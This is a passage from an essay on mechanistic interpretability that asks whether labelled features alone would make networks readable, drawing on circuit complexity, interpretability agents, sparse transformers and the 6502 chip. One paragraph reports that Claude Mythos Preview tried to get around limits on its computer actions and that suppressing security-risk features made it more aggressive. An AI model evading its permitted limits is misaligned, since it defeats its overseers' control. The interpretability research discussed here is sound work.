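The more serious part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is that compression loses edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those cases. This is a good objection to any summary of a model or of one of its parts. Programmers face the same problem when they rely on a function's description, but they can read the code if they become suspicious. A reader of a network can check the underlying details only if those are readable too.

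Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule, through representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components explain little in isolation. The approach may well be more useful in the short run. But a pattern across many neurons is also a compressed description, so it could miss the same edge cases.

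### Circuit problems that are hard even with known units

A more formal case against reading large networks comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons. In one version of the problem, the goal is to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce the network's output on a given input when all the others are switched off. This problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively with size.

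Many related problems are also intractable, and some are hard even to approximate. Others are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. It covers questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?"

A perfect dictionary wouldn't make the worst cases easier, because the units are already given in these problems. Suppose a company wants to hire the smallest team that speaks every language on a list. Even if the company knows exactly which languages each applicant speaks, finding that team is NP-hard. It stays NP-hard even if only two applicants speak each language and no applicant speaks more than three languages.

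A network can contain the same puzzle. Each applicant becomes a feature, and each language becomes a neuron in the next layer that fires if any feature connected to it is active. If the output requires all of those neurons, the smallest set of features that produces it corresponds to the smallest team. This network has the correctly labeled features and sparse connections that researchers hope for, but finding its smallest circuit is still hard in the worst case.

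Adolfi and colleagues also identify less ambitious problems that computers can solve efficiently. One is to find a circuit that works and has at least one part it can't work without. Suppose we switch off a network's 1,000 neurons one by one in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so it must go from right to wrong at some step. We can find such a step in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit that remained just before that step can't work without the neuron we switched off next, but it might also contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes several guarantees that are stronger than this one but weaker than finding the smallest possible circuit.

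These results describe worst cases, and Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Most readers also don't need the smallest circuit. For ordinary programs, finding the smallest part that preserves a given result is worse than NP-hard, because no procedure can do it for every program, for reasons similar to those behind Rice's theorem. Programmers use tools that find a reasonably small part, which sometimes includes code that isn't needed. So the complexity results give no reason to think that networks are less tractable than binaries. They matter most to someone who needs a guarantee, such as an auditor who wants to show that a model has no smaller or simpler route to a dangerous output.

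### What makes a very large program readable

As Olah points out, people often come to understand whole operating systems. But teams do this more often than individuals, and their success depends on several features of how people write software.

Programmers divide code into functions, each of which takes some inputs and returns a result. Once a reader has worked out that a function sorts a list, they can rename it "sort" and understand that step everywhere the program calls it, which might be 1,000 places. Programmers also take many functions from published libraries. Analysis tools can recognise the common ones from their bytes, so the reader often doesn't have to look at them.

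All this relies on boundaries between functions. A convention fixes where a function finds its inputs and leaves its result, and the reader can usually forget what happens inside it. A faulty function can overwrite another function's memory, but the boundaries hold often enough for a reader to work on one part at a time.

Olah may be right to rank meaningful variables above modularity, but without modularity nobody would live long enough to finish reading 50 million instructions.

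### Reuse without firm boundaries

Transformers are designed to reuse the same weights at every position in a text, so a reader who understands a layer at one position doesn't need to study a separate layer for each of the others.

There is also evidence that several components can share a role. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) collects six circuits that human researchers had already explained. One, in LLaMA-7B, tracks which object is in which box using 64 attention heads, which the original researchers sorted into four groups. Another, in GPT-2 Medium, answers questions about the colours of objects using 27 heads in three groups. If such groups are real, a reader can learn three or four roles per circuit instead of one for each head.

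The groups are less reliable than functions, though, because a head's label may only describe what it does on one kind of text. A library function that an analysis tool has matched byte for byte does the same thing every time the program calls it. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", a common type that attends to the token just before the current one. But when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary pieces of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They also found that some heads in the box-tracking circuit didn't consistently behave as originally described.

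Networks seem to have even less that corresponds to a call boundary. Every layer can read whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so nothing in the design hides one part's output from later layers. Parts can also depend on each other without being connected. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, in which two heads in the same layer both carry the third number to the end of the sum.

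| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| The backup head | 98.0% |
| The main head | 74.7% |
| Both | 41.4% |

A reader who tested the backup head by itself would conclude that it hardly matters. The backup head and the head it backs up are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output, and the link between them would not appear as a virtual weight. Programs also have backups, but their code usually includes an explicit condition for using them.

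### What "zooming out" would require

The last of the five hurdles Olah listed in Anthropic's July 2024 notes was "zooming out" from small facts about features to the model as a whole. In software terms, this requires larger units that a reader can summarise and then stop thinking about. A reader could manage a few thousand such units, but not ten million features.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around limits on what it could do on a computer. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, although their labels suggested that it would make the model safer. The blog's explanation is that the model had been using these features to recognise risky actions and hold back from them. The labels were right, but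 to predict the effect of the edit, a reader would also have needed to know the larger process in which the model used the features.

Anthropic has found a promising candidate for larger-scale structure, which Astral Codex Ten also describes. For a word such as "France", the researchers calculated which changes to the model's intermediate activations would make it more likely to output that word, then averaged the result over many prompts. The resulting directions seem to represent the active concepts that the model can report. For example, a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower activates "France", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered as if the question had been about China.

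The blog compares this set of directions to a global workspace, which in one psychological theory is a central system that makes important information available to the rest of the brain. If the comparison holds, a reader could learn a lot by watching what passes through the workspace, just as an analyst can from the data a program sends between its main components. But this wouldn't divide the rest of the network into parts, and it would miss computations that never use the workspace, which the theory implies is often true of routine ones.

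There is decent evidence for reuse in neural networks, some evidence for shared roles and a central channel, and very little for boundaries. The apparent lack of boundaries is a bigger difference from software than the number of features, because boundaries let a reader ignore most of a program.

### Automated reading

Even a network with no helpful boundaries might be readable if AI systems could do most of the reading. A perfect dictionary would make labelling features unnecessary, but the price of labelling them gives some idea of what that reading would cost. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) to label features. It proposes a description, writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that shouldn't,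 runs them through the model being studied, and revises the description. They put the cost at $0.006 per feature with a small language model and projected less than $0.13 with a frontier model. At those rates, labelling ten million features would cost $60,000 with the small model and less than $1.3 million with the frontier model.

Running new texts through the model does test a description, but the evidence that revision improves descriptions is weaker than it looks. When the researchers scored all the descriptions of each feature on seven measures, a revised one came first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original was compared with up to four revised descriptions. If all five were equally likely to come first, a revised one would do so 80 per cent of the time.

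Khan and colleagues tested something closer to the work that would remain once a reader had a perfect dictionary. They gave agents 84 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known program, and told them which attention heads and MLP layers mattered. The agents had to work out what each component did and what the whole circuit was for. The agents observed a component, formed a hypothesis, and tested that hypothesis by altering the component, with up to three attempts. The researchers then compared the agents' answers with the original programs.

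| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Correct description of the task | Code that ran without errors | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not priced (own hardware) |

The agents chose from only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Their detailed descriptions of components were less accurate, scoring at best 0.59 out of 1. Two language models graded the descriptions of components and tasks, and the researchers kept the lower grade. Two people independently graded a sample from ten of the circuits, and their grades mostly agreed with the models'.

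An agent could describe a task correctly without examining the mechanism. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that uses the same Claude model but didn't have to follow the prescribed steps. It altered a component to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from examples of inputs and outputs, without loading the transformer. Overall, it still described the task correctly as often as the agent that followed the steps. An explanation guessed from examples is of little use to someone worried about rare behaviour, because it contains nothing that wasn't already visible in those examples.

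The circuits also averaged only about two components each. For the ten components of the Llama circuit that adds three numbers, human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly in the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with the answer.

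Real models usually have no original program to compare an explanation with. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations of the six published circuits with the human researchers' explanations. The agent was competitive, though it usually didn't match the human explanations completely. But the language model behind it seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results, and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful, as with the previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no human explanation, based on whether components that supposedly have the same function are interchangeable.

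Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose an account of some behaviour depends on ten components. An agent that is right about each one 79 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 9 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Agents built on newer models will probably do better, and it would help if, as Cammarata claims, large models learn narrower, more recognisable neurons. Agents could also use one explanation to catch mistakes in another. But someone still has to test their conclusions by predicting what the model will do on new inputs or after an edit, and rare behaviour is the hardest to test this way.

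## Tests on systems whose vocabulary is already known

A few small systems come close to having a perfect dictionary. Some are transformers that researchers built from a program or trained to keep features separate. Another is a 1970s microprocessor whose transistors are all documented. If these systems are easy to understand, that supports the view that vocabulary is the main obstacle. If they are still hard to understand, we can examine why. They all differ from large language models in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

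### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that applies a function at each position becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects some positions and averages a variable over them becomes an attention head.

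One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to and including the current position. For the input "xacx" it gives 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiled transformer has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP layer computes the mark, and a single attention head computes the fraction.

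The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and labels them. The result is a perfect dictionary with few, clean connections between its entries. A reader with the labels can follow the whole computation in a few minutes.

Compiled models give only weak evidence for the vocabulary-first view, because the compiler also makes other parts of interpretation easier. Lindner and colleagues list several reasons why compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones. The variables line up with individual coordinates, so a reader can see them directly in the activations. Each attention head draws equally on the positions it selects and ignores the rest. RASP also can't express a kind of computation common in language models, in which many components each make a token slightly more or less likely. The researchers recommend treating success on compiled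 models as a minimum bar for an interpretability method.

A perfect dictionary would make up for only the first of these differences. Rotating the residual stream of a compiled model would hide its variables from anyone looking at single coordinates, but a reader with a dictionary could reverse the rotation. If a model's output depends on many small effects, a dictionary would not turn them into an all-or-nothing choice.

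*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers that researchers trained to follow known circuits, most of which came from Tracr. Because their weights were trained instead of compiled directly, these models are closer to ordinary networks. The collection is mainly used to test tools that search for circuits. One such tool, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It found the true circuits substantially more often than subnetwork probing, and about as well as a faster gradient-based method. But each model has only one algorithm to find, whereas a language model has many that share the same parts. The tools also only had to find which parts were involved, not explain what those parts do.

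Researchers who know the right answer can catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes logical formulas in several known steps. The transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the steps it took. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar in their Copenhagen and Denmark example, but had no ground truth to check it against.

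### Making the variables overlap

Researchers can also use compiled models to study superposition when the features are known in advance. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by placing a single matrix between it and the layers. Every layer used this matrix to write to the smaller space and the matrix's transpose to read from it. They trained only the matrix, so that the compressed model would match the original model's final output and the output of each layer.

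The model that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables it needed mostly had dimensions of their own, and it no longer encoded the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the answer. The codes for positions overlapped, as one would expect from *Toy Models of Superposition*, because only one position is active at a time. The token "x" and the mark for "x" also partly overlapped, apparently because they carry nearly the same information.

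A compiled model that sorts numbers works out where each number should go and then moves it there. It stores the destination as a category, so the second of three places is (0, 1, 0). After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the compiled model's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the destination, which the compressed model seems to store as a single number, such as 2 for the second place.

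So even the person who wrote the program could no longer be sure what the features were. Someone using the original labels would look for a direction representing "second place" and find only a position along a scale. This shows that knowing the algorithm isn't enough to supply the dictionary, and that training can change the vocabulary even when researchers explicitly penalise such changes. It isn't evidence against a perfect dictionary, which would by definition list the new variable correctly.

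The compressed models were far too small to show whether overlap makes a network hard to read. With 14 variables, there are at most 196 ordered pairs to check, and a reader who knows the program already knows which ones matter.

### Training a transformer with few connections

Researchers can also force a model to have sparse connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The models started out dense, and the researchers gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point.

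A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with dozens of others, so each concept tends to stay in one place. Many neurons in these models stood for simple things, such as how deeply a list is nested, even though nobody had given the models a vocabulary.

To see how the models did particular jobs, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

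The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

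This circuit is about as readable as a few lines of code. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and another compares this average with a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for every other token. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one gives 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket, as if it were flat.

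The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. These results are impressive by the standard of predicting behaviour on new inputs, because the predictions came from the mechanism and concerned the whole model, not just the circuit.

The evidence covers only a few easy cases, though. The researchers chose three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other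 things.

Some features also remained continuous. When the researchers restricted each part of a circuit to two values, the circuit often still worked, but not always. One part of the bracket circuit needs three values to distinguish being outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Some attention features grow steadily through the text so that the head favours recent tokens. These graded features were still understandable, which supports the earlier conclusion that continuous values are a problem mainly when they follow no common rule.

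*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It compares weight-sparse models with dense ones, including the small language model Pythia-70m, and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in the dense models. Explaining single weights is closer to reading a program line by line than finding a circuit for one task is, although an explained weight may still take part in many different circuits.

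### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are zero. The researchers expect some improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to compete with the best dense ones.

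When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with a small translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The same approach worked less well for predicting a colon. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models, but they suggest that sparse and dense models may share some features.

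### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used models trained on simple stories to repeat the main experiments of Gao and colleagues. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found several signs that the circuits were partly artifacts of the search used to find them.

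The most striking test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The ordinary task was to continue phrases like "when Rita went home" with "she" or "he", and about 10 parts were enough. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No model would plausibly have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. With so many parts to choose from, the search could apparently produce almost any answer by removing the right ones.

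Individual parts could also have different meanings in the full model and the circuit. One part was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit. An attention head attended to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word and got the name another way.

These differences matter when the inputs change. For example, the right continuation of "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" is "him". A model could get this by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or the one opposite to the second name's gender. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where both rules give the same answer. The full model also did well when both names had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the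 77 searches that met the accuracy target found circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender sentences.

Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. He also removed parts by setting them to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages, because zeros gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 parts to the circuit for the pronoun task. So his results don't overturn those of Gao and colleagues, whose bracket circuit led to correct predictions about the full model. But they do cast doubt on the 16-fold reduction, since Gao and colleagues measured it with the same kind of search.

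Someone with a perfect dictionary could still misunderstand the model after naming its features. Correct labels in the full model would have shown which part changed its meaning, but not which of the two rules the model follows. To find that out, the reader would have to trace the connections or try sentences with two men or two women.

It is also unclear how much of the success of sparse models comes from their vocabulary. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that the great advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse interactions with no interference weights. But the same training also made the neurons more meaningful. Both changes make the quotation-mark circuit easier to read, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

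Researchers could try to separate the effects of vocabulary and connections by compressing a sparse model the way Lindner and colleagues compressed theirs. If the features stayed the same while the connections became much denser, any loss of understanding would be due to the connections. Judging by the sorting model, researchers would first have to check that the features had stayed the same.

### A chip with every transistor known

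The closest thing to a test of complete data comes from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had a list of its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and a simulation accurate enough to run video games. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any one by forcing it to stay on. They then tested whether standard methods for studying brains would reveal how the chip works.

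The chip ran the opening seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Most of the methods found clear patterns, but these were often misleading.

| Analysis | Apparent finding | What the chip actually does |
|---|---|---|
| Disable each transistor in turn | 186 transistors are necessary for one game only | Transistors carry out general functions, such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
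| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have characteristic rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results of arithmetic) doesn't influence the other registers | It does influence them |
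| Summarise all activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not enough to understand a system with the methods they tested. Interpretability researchers use similar versions of several of these methods when they disable neurons, describe what neurons respond to, and summarise activations as sums of a few patterns. The study is therefore further evidence that a label based on when a feature is active may not explain what the feature is for.

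The chip study tests the value of a perfect dictionary less directly than it seems to. Knowing what a transistor does is like knowing what a ReLU does, and researchers already know that much about every network. A perfect dictionary of the chip would label its wires "bit 3 of the accumulator" or "carry from the last addition", and the neuroscience methods were applied without such labels. With them, a reader could have seen immediately that the supposed Donkey Kong transistors belonged to an adder. In this respect the study supports the vocabulary-first view.

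The chip had several advantages that a network in superposition lacks. Each wire carries one binary signal, a transistor connects to only a few wires, and the steps are exact. The methods still failed, so clean units and sparse connections aren't enough to make a system understandable. Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped to control exactly which code the chip was running, or to know that it contained adders to look for.

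### How engineers read the same chip

Engineers understand the 6502 very well, including some who had no part in designing it. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the original paper designs are long gone. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman dissolved the casings of some chips in acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope, and worked out from the photographs the list of transistors that Jonas and Kording later used.

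This list was enough to run the chip but not to explain it. As NESdev Wiki's *The ChipSim Simulator* points out, a simulator can run with only the transistors and their connections, but to be useful it also needs the names of the pins and ideally of some internal wires.

Others explained how the circuits work. NESdev Wiki's *Balazs' schematic and documents* describes how Beregnyei Balazs drew a complete circuit diagram from his own photograph of a version of the chip and wrote notes on its parts. Steil (2010), in *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU*, offered a conference audience "3510 transistors in 60 minutes". Engineers could even explain behaviour that the manual doesn't cover, which is the best sign of how deeply they understood the chip. Its designers defined only 151 of the 256 possible instruction codes. *How MOS 6502 Illegal Opcodes really work* explains why many of the other 105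 do useful things anyway. Some, for example, load the same value into two registers because they trigger the control signals of two ordinary load instructions at once.

Knowledge of logic gates explains part of this success. A few transistors form a gate, such as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. An engineer who recognises the standard arrangements can convert the transistors into gates almost mechanically. The chip has about 1,000 pull-up transistors, and each gate in this type of circuit normally has one, so the resulting diagram has roughly 1,000 gates.

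A thousand gates is still a lot to make sense of, but the engineers knew that a processor would have registers, an adder, a clock and a circuit for decoding instructions. They also had the manual, so they could run a known instruction and see which parts of the chip responded. Some also had documents from the time. NESdev Wiki has pages on a block diagram of the chip and on Atari's schematics for the nearly identical 6507. Some of the designers were still around, including Bill Mensch, who understood the chip from the silicon up to the whole system, according to Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*.

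The engineers therefore probably needed to know about gates to understand what each small piece does, and about conventions to know which larger pieces to look for. Nobody has tested this by giving the list of transistors to someone who knows about gates but has never heard of a processor. A neural network's basic operations correspond to the gates, but nobody planned its internal parts or wrote a manual for them. Researchers have partly made up for this by borrowing theories from elsewhere, as when Nanda and colleagues used trigonometry to explain how a network does modular addition, and by learning to recognise common types of attention head. A perfect dictionary would provide names for the wires, which Jonas and Kording's methods lacked, but it wouldn't show that there is an adder.

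### The cases compared

The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each obstacle matters. The systems understood most fully were small and also had sparse connections, at least in the right units. The chip is the most useful comparison because it appears in the table twice with the same parts and connections, so the difference in understanding must come from what the people studying it knew and how they worked. The table also includes three transformers from earlier sections: the network that adds numbers, the one that picks the largest of four numbers, and the tiny language model with 331 million virtual weights.

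| System | Vocabulary known | Interactions sparse | Values discrete | Size | How far people understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compiled with Tracr | Yes, by construction | Yes | Mostly | 14 dimensions in the main example | Completely, by construction |
| Compressed sorting model | Only for the original version | Less so | Less so | Fewer dimensions than the original | Researchers identified the variable that had changed |
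| Weight-sparse transformer | Partly, after inspection | Yes | Partly | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three simple circuits, with doubts about the search method |
| 6502 chip, neuroscience methods | Basic parts only | Yes | Yes | 3,510 transistors | Very little |
| 6502 chip, engineers | Yes, with help from manuals and conventions | Yes | Yes | 3,510 transistors | Almost completely |
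| Modular addition network | Yes, once researchers had found the frequencies | Yes, in those units | No | 512 neurons | Almost completely, after later work on the MLP layer in related networks |
| Largest-of-four network | Yes | One strong pattern plus noise | Inputs and outputs only | 32 dimensions | Well enough to predict it, but strong guarantees took far more calculation |
| One-layer language model | Yes for tokens and outputs, partly for the rest | No | Inputs only | 2.9 million parameters | Individual examples, not the whole model |
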